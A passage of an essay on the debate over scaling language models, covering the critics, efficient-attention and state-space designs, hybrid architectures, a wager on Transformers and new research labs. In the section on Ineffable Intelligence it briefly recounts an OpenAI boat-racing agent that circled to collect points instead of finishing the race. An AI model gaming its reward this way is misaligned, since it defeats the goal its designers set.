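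As a defendant, Nadella had an interest in stressing the danger, but the emails from 2017 and 2018 show that his colleagues saw it too. He also said that nobody else had been willing to fund OpenAI, which is not quite right. Microsoft's $1 billion was 85% of what investors had put into the new company, so the others must have contributed nearly $180 million.

Elon Musk was an earlier sceptic, according to testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Brockman recalled Musk calling a predecessor of ChatGPT "stupid" and telling its developers that "kids on the internet could do a better job" (Bloomberg Law, *Brockman Says Musk's Lack of AI Knowledge Was Concern at OpenAI*, 2026). The article does not name the model, and Brockman was a defendant describing a conversation from almost a decade before. If he remembered correctly, Musk judged the system by what it could do at the time, while its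 developers judged it by how it was improving.

Musk agreed that compute was important. According to OpenAI's timeline, he said in January 2018 that the laboratory was on a path to certain failure unless it merged with his car company, Tesla, and in December that it should raise "billions per year immediately or forget it". He objected that OpenAI was too small and poor to compete, and Microsoft's money addressed part of that objection. The trial did not settle whose account of those years was right. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reported that the jury rejected Musk's claims because he had filed them too late, without ruling on their merits.

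### Could it work?

Investors and rival laboratories mostly questioned the cost or the timing, but academic critics had deeper objections. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a program trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. They defined meaning as the link between a linguistic form, such as a string of words, and what the speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something outside language. A language model's training data contain only the forms, so by this argument no increase in size would teach it meaning.

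"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn its meaning. The paper illustrated this with two people stranded on separate islands who message each other through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in the signals without ever having seen the islands, and then cuts the wire and answers in place of one of them. It can keep up small talk, but when the other person faces an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, its advice is useless because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is.

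Bender and Koller asked GPT-2 to continue "Three plus five equals", got wrong answers, and argued that the problem was beyond any model trained on text alone. GPT-3, which OpenAI presented the same year, was trained only on text and could add two-digit numbers. The octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment also has less to learn from than language models do. It overhears only two people's conversations, while the web contains instructions for building weapons, descriptions of bears and accounts of encounters with them.

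Further evidence came from *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022), which trained a small Transformer only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The researchers could work out from the network's internal vectors which pieces were on which squares, and when they changed those vectors, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. The model had learned to represent the board from the moves alone. Othello has simple, fixed rules, so the experiment is weaker evidence about language, but it refutes the general claim that training a model to predict sequences can only teach it surface patterns.

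The definitional part of the argument still holds. If meaning requires an intention to communicate, a model that gives excellent advice about bears may still not mean anything by it. Philosophers and linguists can reasonably care about this, but a laboratory deciding whether to train the next model only needed to know whether the advice would be good.

Gary Marcus's objections were more practical. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) he listed ten weaknesses, including the need for huge amounts of data, trouble with open-ended inference and answers nobody could fully trust. He also tested new models as they came out. When he asked GPT-2 how many trophies are on a table if someone puts down two and then adds another, it answered five. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (March 2022) he argued that scaling laws measure prediction, not comprehension, that they might not last, and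 that AI needed to combine neural networks with symbol manipulation.

Gary Marcus's essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" appeared in March 2022, the same month DeepMind published Chinchilla. Models went on improving for years, so the title was wrong as a near-term forecast. Several of his arguments held up better, including that loss is a poor guide to what a model understands and that models give unreliable answers, which is still a problem in 2026. The remedy he proposed, combining neural networks with symbolic systems, has also partly arrived, since models now run code and have their proofs checked in Lean, which works by strict symbolic rules. Many advocates of hybrid systems had expected that developers would have to redesign the network, but developers instead connected these programs to a Transformer from outside.

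The dispute was hard to settle because the two sides interpreted the same failure differently. Marcus thought a wrong answer about trophies showed that something was missing from the design. Supporters of scaling saw it as a result for one model size, which mattered mainly if the next size did no better. Branwen challenged the critics to name a specific task and number that would change their minds. That was a fair request, but Branwen also knew of no supporter of scaling who had predicted GPT-3's abilities quantitatively.

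### Should anyone do it?

In 2021, Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, which asked whether language models could be too big. A stochastic parrot is a program that stitches together pieces of language according to their probabilities, without reference to meaning. This part of the paper depends on the earlier argument about form, but most of the rest would hold even if models understood every word.

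The researchers were concerned that the people harmed by training these models were often not the ones who benefited. Training uses a lot of electricity, and the people most exposed to climate change are often those whose languages the models serve worst. They also warned that even a very large collection of web text may not be representative, because some people write much more online than others. OpenAI had selected GPT-2's training pages by their popularity on Reddit, and a survey had found that about two thirds of Reddit's American users were men and a similar share were under 30. The researchers added that developers had collected more text than they could document, that readers may mistake fluent output for something a person has thought through, and that the race for size drew effort away from other research. They recommended weighing these problems before starting a project and limiting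 datasets to what a team could afford to document.

Gebru and Mitchell led an AI ethics team at Google. The company asked for the paper to be withdrawn or its employees' names removed. Gebru left in December 2020. She said Google had fired her, while the company said it had accepted her resignation. It dismissed Mitchell two months later. Google evidently had several reasons to be careful about language models in public, some of which had little to do with whether scaling worked.

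The replies were strongest on energy. The paper used an estimate of 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide for one especially compute-intensive search for a better network design. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, Patterson and colleagues (2021) calculated that the search had actually emitted 88 times less. They put GPT-3's training at about 550 tonnes, the yearly emissions of 110 people at the five-tonne average Bender and colleagues had used. That is small for a product with millions of users. However, most of Patterson's group worked for Google, which had a stake in the answer, and the largest training runs now cost about 100 times as much as GPT-3's.

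The points about data have held up better. Models still reproduce biases from their training text, and companies publish little about the data used to train their best models.

Whether scaling would work and whether it was desirable are separate questions that need different evidence. GPT-3's ability to add counted against the claim that a model trained only on text would never learn to, but it had no bearing on whether developers should know what is in their training data. Greater capability can also make some of these concerns worse, because more people rely on the model and its false statements are more convincing. Supporters of scaling often answered *Stochastic Parrots* by pointing to new abilities, which addressed only the claim in its title and left its other objections unanswered. Some critics made the reverse mistake and treated harms as a sign that the method would soon stop working.

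### What language researchers believed in 2022

The clearest record of opinion is *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 480 people who work on language technology. It ran in May and June 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, and its main results come from the 327 respondents who had recently published at least two papers in the field's leading outlets. Respondents gave their own view on each statement and guessed how many of their colleagues would agree with it.

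In a survey of language technology researchers, only 17% agreed that scaled-up versions of existing techniques, with the compute and data that might exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in their field. On average, respondents guessed that 47% would agree. Most (72%) thought the field paid too much attention to scale. Respondents were evenly divided on Bender and Koller's question of whether a model trained only on text could understand language, with 51% agreeing that it could, in principle, in some non-trivial sense.

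The scaling statement covered every important problem and allowed no new methods, so someone could reject it and still expect GPT-4 to be a great improvement on GPT-3. Brown and colleagues, who expected pure prediction to reach its limits, might well have rejected it. The low figure is therefore poor evidence that researchers thought scaling was useless, and the high guess may partly reflect how much attention a few large models were getting.

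Incentives probably also influenced the answers. Most university groups could not afford to train a model of GPT-3's size, so they would have little left to contribute if scaling were enough. For a company that owned the computers, believing that scaling was enough was a reason to spend more. A survey cannot show how much respondents were influenced by incentives rather than by the arguments, and a belief that suits someone's career may still be true. No one has cleanly tested the statement itself, because developers added reinforcement learning and outside tools long before they found out how far pretraining alone could go.

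## Rival designs: efficient attention, state-space models and hybrids

While some researchers scaled up the Transformer, others tried to replace parts of it. They usually targeted attention, because its computation grows with the square of the input length. GPT-3 already reduced this computation modestly by restricting each token to attending to nearby ones in every second layer. Gwern Branwen catalogued many bolder proposals, hoping for models that could process whole books, videos or genomes.

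Designs that take less than quadratic time probably give up something that ordinary attention, known as full attention, provides. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* cites a proof by Duman Keles and colleagues that full attention needs quadratic time if a conjecture in complexity theory is true.

### Linear attention

While a Transformer writes text, each attention layer keeps the key and value of every earlier token, because any of them may match the next query. This store, called the KV cache, grows with every token, and the layer rereads all of it for each new token. Linear attention replaces the cache with a table of fixed size. Codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a blog post about a Chinese model, explains the method.

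In ordinary attention, the weight on each earlier token's value v comes from an exponential of the match between the query q and that token's key k. Linear attention uses the match itself as the weight, so the sum can be rearranged:

output = Σ (q · kᵢ) vᵢ = qᵀS, where S = Σ kᵢvᵢᵀ

Each kᵢvᵢᵀ is a table whose entry in row a and column b is the key's a-th number times the value's b-th number. Because the table doesn't depend on the query, the layer can add it to the running total S as soon as it reads the token, then discard the key and the value. Ordinary attention cannot do this because the query can't be factored out of the exponential in each weight.

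A small example shows what this loses. Suppose keys have two numbers and values have one, so S is only a pair of numbers. "Boots" has the key (1, 0) and the value 5, and "plumber" has the key (0, 1) and the value 2. S is then (5, 2), and a query of (1, 0) returns exactly 5. Adding "boiler", with the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value 10, changes what the queries for both earlier words return, because its key overlaps with theirs.

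The delta rule reduces the damage. Before writing, the layer looks up what the table already returns for the new key, here 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.6, and then adds the key multiplied by only the missing 5.4.

| | S | Query for "boots" (correct: 5) | Query for "plumber" (correct: 2) | Query for "boiler" (correct: 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before "boiler" | (5, 2) | 5 | 2 | |
| "Boiler" simply added | (11, 10) | 11 | 10 | 14.6 |
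| "Boiler" added by the delta rule | (8.24, 6.32) | 8.24 | 6.32 | 10 |

The newest entry is now exact, and the older ones have smaller errors. In Kimi K3 each table has 128 rows and 128 columns, however long the text is. At most 128 keys of that length can be free of overlap, so in a text of more than 128 tokens the layer can't return every token's value separately.

Current designs also let old entries fade. Alibaba's Qwen team (2026), in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture*, describe a layer called Gated DeltaNet, which computes two numbers between 0 and 1 from each token, α for fading and β for the strength of writing:

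Fade: S ← αS
Compare: e = v − Sᵀk
Write: S ← S + βkeᵀ
Read: output = Sᵀq

The example above corresponds to α = β = 1. The tenth token takes as much work as the millionth.

### Mamba and state-space models

A state-space model also reads text into a memory of fixed size, but it comes from the mathematics that engineers use to describe systems changing over time. The best-known one for language is Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao published in December 2023. In simplified form, each memory number h changes with the input x as follows:

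hₜ = aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜxₜ, where aₜ = e^(−λΔₜ)
output = cₜhₜ

The network learns the rate λ and computes Δ, b and c from each token. A small Δ leaves the memory almost unchanged, while a large one erases most of it. Suppose λ is 1 and the layer has stored a number at "boots" to mark the subject as plural. Seven words separate "boots" from "are" in the sentence about the plumber. If Δ is 0.01 for each of them, 93% of the stored number remains after the seven words, compared with 3% if Δ is 0.5.

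The gates of an LSTM have a similar effect, but the LSTM computes them from its previous state, so it has to process the tokens in order. Mamba computes its equivalents from the input alone, which allows a computer to merge two steps into one before it knows the starting state:

h₂ = a₂a₁h₀ + (a₂b₁x₁ + b₂x₂)

A GPU can merge neighbouring tokens in pairs, then merge the pairs, and cover 1,024 tokens in about ten rounds. According to The Sequence's *Beyond Transformer*, reformulating recurrent networks in this way answers the objection that they cannot make full use of a GPU during training. It is still unclear whether a fixed-size memory can hold enough information.

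Mamba stores 16 memory numbers for each channel in a layer, however long the text is. Gu and Dao reported that their largest model, with 2.8 billion parameters, matched Transformers twice its size and generated text up to five times as fast. For the 2024 paper *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*, researchers at the chip maker NVIDIA trained models with 8 billion parameters. The pure state-space models matched or beat a Transformer on many standard tests, but did worse on tasks that required copying from the prompt or learning from examples in it. A hybrid with a few attention layers beat the Transformer on all 12 standard tests.

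Moonshot, the company that makes the Kimi models, found a similar weakness on three artificial tasks: reproducing a palindrome, recalling the value that belongs to one of many keys, and keeping track of a stack of items. Codepointer reports that Mamba's successor, Mamba-2, scored zero on all three by the time sequences reached 1,024 tokens. Mamba-2 lets old content fade but has no delta rule, which would remove an outdated entry before writing a new one. Moonshot was comparing its own design with a rival's on tasks that require precise recall, so the result is better evidence of what fading memory loses than of how well Mamba-2 handles ordinary text.

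### Few changes survived a common test

The inventors of these designs usually ran their own comparisons with the standard Transformer, each using their own software and data. A new design can win because its inventors tuned it more carefully than the Transformer. For *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Narang and colleagues at Google rebuilt many published changes to the Transformer in one codebase, trained them under the same conditions, and found that most made no meaningful difference.

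Some small architectural changes helped. For example, developers have widely adopted gated versions of the feed-forward network that follows attention in each layer. Testing every architecture with the same training settings can be unfair to larger changes, because a new architecture may need its own settings. The Qwen team found that its new architecture and training algorithm together worked best with a higher learning rate and more text per training step than before.

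In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay and colleagues (2022), also at Google, trained ten architectures at a range of sizes. The ten included Performer, which uses a form of linear attention, and designs with no attention. The best architecture at one size was often not the best at another. The ordinary Transformer improved most steadily as it grew, although it did not lead at every size.

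Baidu's 2017 study found that different recurrent networks improved at the same rate with more data, which suggested that a better design keeps its advantage. Tay and colleagues showed that this does not hold across more varied designs. A laboratory that tests a new idea only on small models may therefore reject a design that would do better at larger sizes, or adopt one that would do worse. OpenAI's 2020 comparison of Transformers with LSTMs covered many sizes, which made it better evidence than a comparison at one size.

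### Reading a compute multiplier off two curves

At equal compute, two designs often differ in loss by only a percent or so. The compute multiplier expresses that difference in terms of training compute. *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as the compute the standard design needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute the new design needs. On a graph of loss against compute, each design has a falling curve, and a horizontal line at the chosen loss crosses the two curves at the compute values used in the ratio.

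A recent example, *Multi-Branch Transformer* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), splits the middle layers of a Transformer into two to four stacks that run side by side, then merges the results. The design keeps full attention, so the computation attention needs still grows with the square of the input length. Each model is a mixture of experts, in which a layer contains 64 small networks but uses only 8 for each token. The models range from 0.8 to 2.1 billion total parameters.

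Li and colleagues fitted a curve to each design at four sizes, where C is compute and A and α are constants:

loss = A × C^(−α)

Two of the four sizes are enough to show the method. Compute is in petaflop/s-days:

| | Compute and loss, smallest size | Compute and loss, third size | α | Compute to reach a loss of 2.500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.367, 2.653 | 1.503, 2.471 | 0.0504 | 1.19 |
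| Two branches | 0.371, 2.622 | 1.516, 2.444 | 0.0499 | 0.96 |

For the standard design, α is ln(2.653 / 2.471) divided by ln(1.503 / 0.367), or 0.0504. The compute needed for a loss of 2.500 is then 0.367 × (2.653 / 2.500)^(1/0.0504), or 1.19. The same steps give 0.96 for the branched design, so the standard design needs 1.19 / 0.96, or 1.24, times as much compute. Li and colleagues got a ratio of 1.23 from all four sizes. Their final versions, in which the branches share one cache, had ratios of 1.16 to 1.26 and generated text up to 51% faster. Loss falls so slowly as compute grows that a loss only about 1% lower is worth nearly a quarter more compute.

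They trained each model once, with a single random seed, but the branched design outperformed the standard one by a similar margin at all four sizes. They also tuned the learning rate more thoroughly for the standard model, which should favor it over their own design. Their figures leave out the compute of the final layer, as OpenAI's 2020 study did. Counting it in the two-size example lowers the multiplier from 1.24 to about 1.21.

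The main uncertainty is whether the multiplier holds at larger sizes. If a multiplier of 1.26 held for a training run costing $500 million, the new design would save about $100 million, but such runs produce models hundreds of times larger than those Li and colleagues trained. According to *Nested Sparsity for Scalable Pretraining and Continual Learning*, the multiplier is the same at every loss if the two designs follow scaling laws with the same exponents. If the exponents differ, the advantage grows or shrinks with size, as in Tay and colleagues' experiments.

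Efficient attention saves proportionally more compute on long texts than on short ones, so a test at 4,096 tokens can understate its value at a million tokens.

A multiplier also measures only the loss, and some faults appear later. The Qwen team tried removing word-position information from its full-attention layers. This made little difference during pretraining, but after the later training stages the model was much more likely to keep writing without stopping. Another change steadily lowered the loss, but scores on practical tests stopped rising.

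### The hardware lottery

A multiplier counts operations, but developers pay for machine time, and some operations run much faster than others. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then at Google, used the title phrase for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. One of her examples was neural networks, which had to wait for suitable machines. She recalled that Google needed 16,000 processor cores in 2012 to train a network that recognised cats in images, and that a year later another group did it with two cores and four GPUs.

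The Transformer consists mostly of large matrix multiplications, which GPUs do very quickly. Sasha Rush, a computer scientist at Cornell Tech, told Potts (2022, *Podcast episode*) that because the Transformer works, chip makers build support for it into their hardware, which makes it more dominant and other designs harder to explore. Rush thought this was bad in the long term, but perhaps the fastest way to larger models in the short term.

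Kimi K3 shows how large the penalty for departing from the standard design can be. Codepointer notes that the matrix-multiplication units on NVIDIA's H100 chip can do about 990 trillion operations a second, while its general-purpose cores can do about 67 trillion. Linear attention updates its table one token at a time, which is too small a job for the matrix units. If the two kinds of work ran one after the other at those speeds, moving just 2% of a design's operations to the general-purpose cores would cancel a compute multiplier of 1.26.

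Moonshot's engineers rewrote the update to process 16 tokens at a time, so a text of a million tokens takes 62,500 consecutive steps instead of a million. They also changed the mathematics to suit the chip. In the earlier version, a row of the table could fade to almost nothing in one step. In K3, a row always keeps at least 0.7% of its strength from one step to the next, which lets the software use a faster kind of matrix multiplication.

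The software that serves models to users also had to change. Many requests begin with the same text, such as a long list of instructions, and servers save work by reusing the cache for that part. A server can cut a list of keys and values at any token, but it cannot remove later tokens from a table that mixes tokens together. It therefore has to save copies of the table at chosen points. Moonshot, which publishes its models under the name Kimi, reported that its linear attention caused such difficulties and that it had contributed code to vLLM, a program many companies use to run models, to address them (Kimi, 2026).

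Defenders of the Transformer can reply that a good fit with existing hardware is a real merit. A laboratory that has to train a model on next year's budget gains nothing from a design that would be faster only on chips nobody makes. The Transformer's original advantage in 2017 came largely from its fit with the hardware. Moonshot's work also suggests that the outcome of the hardware lottery can change.

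Hooker's point still applies to the evidence researchers collect. Speed on current chips is a good reason to use a design now, but a poor guide to how it would perform with software and hardware built for it. Moonshot had the resources to write its own software, but a university group with a new idea usually doesn't, so its design may look slower than it needs to be.

### Hybrids in current models

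By 2026 several developers had settled on a compromise in which most layers use a memory of fixed size and the rest keep full attention. The Qwen team tested it by training three versions of a model with 25 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active for each token. One had full attention throughout. In the other two, only one layer in four did, while the rest used either Gated DeltaNet or a sliding window, in which each token sees only the last 128. All three trained on 400 billion tokens in short pieces and then 80 billion in longer ones. The scores are percentages:

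| Three layers in four use | MMLU (exam questions) | MATH (competition problems) | EvalPlus (code) | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 62.7 | 49.4 | 51.0 | 49.9 |
| Sliding window | 66.3 | 45.5 | 52.1 | 51.2 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 66.3 | 54.0 | 49.7 | 53.8 |

The Gated DeltaNet version, which uses less compute, beat full attention on eight of the nine tests. The Qwen team caution that the comparison does not show which component caused each gain. They kept the full-attention layers because it is hard to retrieve an exact token from far back with a fixed-size memory, and they found these layers particularly important for long texts.

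For Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, the finished model, the team replaced the remaining full-attention layers with sparse attention late in pretraining. A small scoring network divides the earlier text into blocks, averages the keys in each block, and compares these averages with the current query. The layer then performs ordinary attention on the tokens in the highest-scoring blocks. The team first trained the scorer for 1,000 steps to imitate the attention pattern of the original layers, so the sparse layers depended on already having trained full-attention layers.

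Sparse attention has different drawbacks from linear attention. It still stores a key and a value for every token, so its memory keeps growing. It can return an exact token if the scorer picks the right block, but a mistake by the scorer hides the whole block. The scoring work still grows with the square of the text's length, divided by the number of tokens in a block. At a million tokens, the Qwen team measured the attention step as 7.6 times faster when reading a prompt and 4.9 times faster when writing.

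Moonshot tried its hybrid on a smaller model first. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, reported that it was the first linear-attention hybrid to beat full attention in fair comparisons, on short texts as well as long ones. Kimi K3 followed in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters. Of its 93 layers, 69 use linear attention and 24 use full attention with a compressed cache. The saving in memory depends on length, because the fixed tables take up 232 megabytes from the first token. Codepointer's figures for each layer imply these totals for one user's text:

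| Tokens | Kimi K3's hybrid | All 93 layers with full attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.26 GB | 0.11 GB |
| 10,000 | 0.51 GB | 1.07 GB |
| 100,000 | 3.0 GB | 10.7 GB |
| 1,000,000 | 27.9 GB | 107 GB |

The hybrid needs more memory than a comparable full-attention model for sequences shorter than about 2,900 tokens. GPT-3's context window was shorter than that, so this particular design would not have saved OpenAI any memory in 2020. At a million tokens the hybrid needs about a quarter as much memory, and longer sequences barely improve that ratio because the memory used by its 24 full-attention layers still grows with every token.

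*Kimi K3* (2026), the technical report, says overall scaling efficiency improved about 2.5 times over the previous model, K2. That figure combines the effects of changes to the architecture, training methods and data, so outsiders can't tell how much came from linear attention. The Qwen team's comparison with their earlier flagship has the same problem. Their new model beats it on eight of 14 tests with about a ninth of the training compute, but they also changed the training algorithm and other parts of the network.

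NVIDIA's Nemotron-H models of 2025 replace most attention layers with Mamba layers, which need less computation. The company reported that the models were at least as accurate as comparable open Transformers and up to three times as fast. All of these figures come from developers testing their own products, but they gain some support from the fact that three companies with different methods decided to keep some attention layers.

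### MiniMax changes course twice

The Chinese company MiniMax's change of design shows that the choice was not obvious. Its M1 model of June 2025 was a hybrid that used a form of linear attention. M2, released that October, went back to full attention in all 62 layers, as VentureBeat reported. *MiniMax Goes Sparse* (2026) quotes the company's blog as explaining that efficient attention "wasn't production-ready yet".

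MiniMax also said in that blog post that its earlier hybrid had matched full attention on the popular tests of the time, and that weaknesses in multi-step reasoning appeared only at larger scale. If so, tests like the Qwen team's nine may miss the damage that matters most. The software for linear attention was also less mature, so it did not deliver all of the theoretical saving in practice.

In June 2026 MiniMax dropped full attention again, this time using sparse attention for M3. It said that software agents, which work on one task for hours, need very long contexts, and it called quadratic growth an "inherent flaw" of full attention. At a million tokens, M3 needs a twentieth of the previous model's compute per token, reads prompts more than 9 times as fast and writes more than 15 times as fast. Part of the gain came from having the GPU read each block of keys and values only once. MiniMax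 wrote that sparse attention matched full attention on "the vast majority of capabilities" in its tests, but did not list the exceptions.

MiniMax judged efficient attention unready in October 2025 but ready eight months later, after switching to a kind that keeps every token. It also had a stronger reason to make the change because its agents process long texts, and efficient attention saves little computation on short ones.

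### The Rush and Frankle wager

Rush made a bet with Jonathan Frankle, then a professor at Harvard, on whether a "Transformer-like" model would still have the best results on most language-processing tests on 1 January 2027. Frankle bet that it would, and Rush that it would not, according to Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a prediction market that follows the bet.

Rush told Potts in October 2022 that he had taken his side of the bet out of optimism about scientific exploration. He was interested in S4, a state-space model that Gu had worked on before Mamba, and had just given a talk concluding that nothing important in the Transformer's core design had changed in five years. Even so, he expected to lose. He said companies have to plan very large training runs years ahead, so they would avoid major changes even if a better architecture existed.

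The proposition does not define "Transformer-like", and hybrids fall in the gap. When Potts asked whether any model with the Transformer's kind of attention would mean defeat, Rush answered that he and Frankle would have to work it out. A trader on Manifold reported that Rush accepts a mixture of experts as a Transformer if the experts are. Another trader asked there about hybrids, but the comments include no ruling on them from Rush or Frankle. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?*, a separate market, has a definition that could serve. It requires attention to do most of the work of passing information between tokens, and it counts linear attention. The answer for each model depends on the definition:

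| What "Transformer-like" might require | Kimi K3 | Nemotron-H | Pure Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least some full attention | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mostly attention, including linear attention | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| Mostly full attention | No | No | No |

Kimi K3 would count in Rush's favor only under the strictest definition, and even then it would not decide the bet, because its developers acknowledge that it trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall when it came out. Anthropic and OpenAI have not published the architectures of those models, so under a strict reading the two men could not check who had won. Rush would win clearly only if a model without attention led most tests, and none does.

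Forecasters mostly agreed with Frankle. On a similar question on the forecasting site Metaculus (2024), 19 forecasters in November 2025 put the chance that Transformers would still lead on most language tests at the start of 2027 at 98%. Manifold's market on the wager itself stood at 64% in April 2026. Both figures come from small groups, and the lower one probably reflects doubts about how Rush and Frankle will treat hybrids.

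## Research bets against today's language models, 2025 and 2026

Rush and Frankle's wager is about how a model passes information between tokens. Most of the biggest bets of 2025 and 2026 are about other things, such as what a model learns from and whether it can keep learning after release.

Ilya Sutskever, who in 2017 attributed 95% of progress in AI to running big experiments quickly, has since left OpenAI and co-founded Safe Superintelligence. He calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. He thinks the scale is now so big that "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers", as the AI publication Transformer quotes him. His dates describe budgets better than they describe ideas, since Google was already enlarging LSTMs in 2016, and research during the age of scaling produced Chinchilla, InstructGPT and the first reasoning models. Larger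 models also keep getting better, so Sutskever's claim is a forecast about where the next big gain will come from.

### AMI Labs: leaving out the details

Yann LeCun left Meta in late 2025, after about 12 years as its chief AI scientist, and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs in Paris. The company raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026), and is valued at $3.5 billion, according to the encyclopedia article *Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs*. LeCun considers large language models a dead end, as he explained at a July conference covered in Dina's *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026).

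AMI Labs itself makes a narrower objection. It acknowledges on its website that models trained to predict raw data have been "astonishingly successful" with language, but argues that they work badly on data from cameras and other sensors, much of which is unpredictable.

A language model can handle uncertainty by giving a probability to each token in a fixed list, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. Suppose a video shows a ball rolling past a tree. The ball covers 100 pixels and the moving leaves cover 4,000. If a model makes equal errors on every pixel, the ball accounts for about 2% of the loss, and most of the training goes toward predicting leaves, which the model can never do. GPT-3's objective had a milder form of this flaw, since it counted every token equally. AMI Labs is therefore mainly criticising the training objective, but also the data, because it wants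 models to learn from more than text.

LeCun's alternative is the Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns the current observation into a vector s and the next observation into a vector s′. A second network, the predictor, receives s and the action a that the system took, and has to produce s′:

loss = |predictor(s, a) − s′|² + penalty for vectors that are too alike

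The encoder can drop the leaves because the loss doesn't require the system to redraw them. Without the penalty, it could turn every observation into the same vector, and the prediction would always be perfect. To plan, the system runs the predictor on several possible action sequences and picks the one that ends closest to its goal. LeCun calls such a system a world model, meaning something that enables an agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions" (quoted in O'Brien, 2026, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*). Other companies use the term for programs that generate realistic scenes.

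The evidence comes from short robot tasks and simulations. V-JEPA 2-AC, a model from LeCun's time at Meta, plans each action in about 16 seconds, while planning by generating pixels takes about four minutes, according to *From Generation to Simulation* (2026). French Tech Journal (2025) describes a much smaller model, with about 15 million parameters, that trains on one GPU in hours. In four simulated environments, it planned 48 times as fast as systems built on large pretrained models. The experiments in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models* (2026) bear most directly on the company's argument, because predicting vectors held up better than predicting raw observations when the observations were unpredictable.

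Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, proved that one version of the method recovers the hidden variables behind its observations, such as the position of the ball. The proof assumes that these variables change with the same statistics at all times, plus some random noise, which is not true of a vase that falls and breaks. Tech Times reported that preprints from LeCun's circle showed current models to be brittle.

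In the newest result, from October 2026, LeCun and Randall Balestriero reported that a small text model had formed what Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*, described as a better picture of the world than that of a language model 660 times its size. They measured this by how closely text models agreed with vision models. The two agree when the text model arranges captions the way the vision model arranges the matching photographs, for example with cats near dogs and far from boats. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) describes a JEPA with 109 million parameters, trained on texts that accompany images, that agreed with several vision models more closely than any language model tested, the largest of which had 72 billion parameters.

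For comparison, the researchers trained the same encoder on the same texts to predict the next token, so the architecture cannot explain the gain. They attribute it to how they grouped related texts in each training sample. A JEPA can thus use a standard Transformer, despite the word "architecture" in its name, and the difference is in the training. But agreement with a vision model has no practical use in itself, and captions are better preparation for the test than the general text the large models were trained on.

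It remains unclear whether next-token prediction can produce a world model. The Transformer trained on Othello moves formed a picture of the board. In a later study described in the publication Transformer, a network learned to predict New York driving directions almost perfectly, but its internal map contained impossible routes. Oliver Cameron, who runs the world-model company Odyssey, calls today's general-purpose world models "sort of GPT-2 equivalents". Training data is also a problem for world models. Video of everyday tasks is much harder to collect than text, so some companies pay people to film themselves doing laundry.

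### Ineffable Intelligence: learning without human data

David Silver led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind from 2013 until January 2026, when he left to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. In April, investors put $1.1 billion into the company in Europe's largest seed round ever, valuing it at $5 billion, according to Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026). In June, the company chose Google Cloud's newest GPUs to build what it calls "superlearners", according to Adshead's *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (2026).

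Silver objects that language models learn from what people have already written. He expects superhuman ability to come from systems that learn from their own experience. He does not predict that language models will fail. He wrote that generative language, video and code were "in good hands", and that he wanted to give reinforcement learning a place to reach its full ambition.

His best evidence is AlphaZero, the 2017 DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself and then beat Stockfish, one of the strongest conventional programs. Chess suits this method unusually well. A computer can simulate the rules exactly, and a beginner playing itself faces an equally weak opponent, so it sometimes wins and can learn from those wins. Other tasks rarely offer such easy first rewards. A program that picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about one chance in 10⁴⁷ of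 producing a particular ten-token answer. DeepSeek's R1-Zero got its first rewards because it had been pretrained on human text, and Ineffable has to find another way to get them.

It also depends more heavily on choosing the right reward. In an early OpenAI experiment, a program that controlled a boat in a racing game went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher, told Transformer that language models may be safer than systems that learn only from their own experience, because they pick up roughly normal human values from text.

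### Sutton's objection and Amodei's reply

Silver was a doctoral student of Richard Sutton, who wrote *The Bitter Lesson*, an essay that supporters of scaling often quote. But Sutton thinks language models amount to roughly a quarter of intelligence, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Sutton has founded Oak Lab in Toronto with his former student Khurram Javed. The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports that he considers current deep learning methods "weak and inefficient" and thinks they need "fundamentally new ideas".

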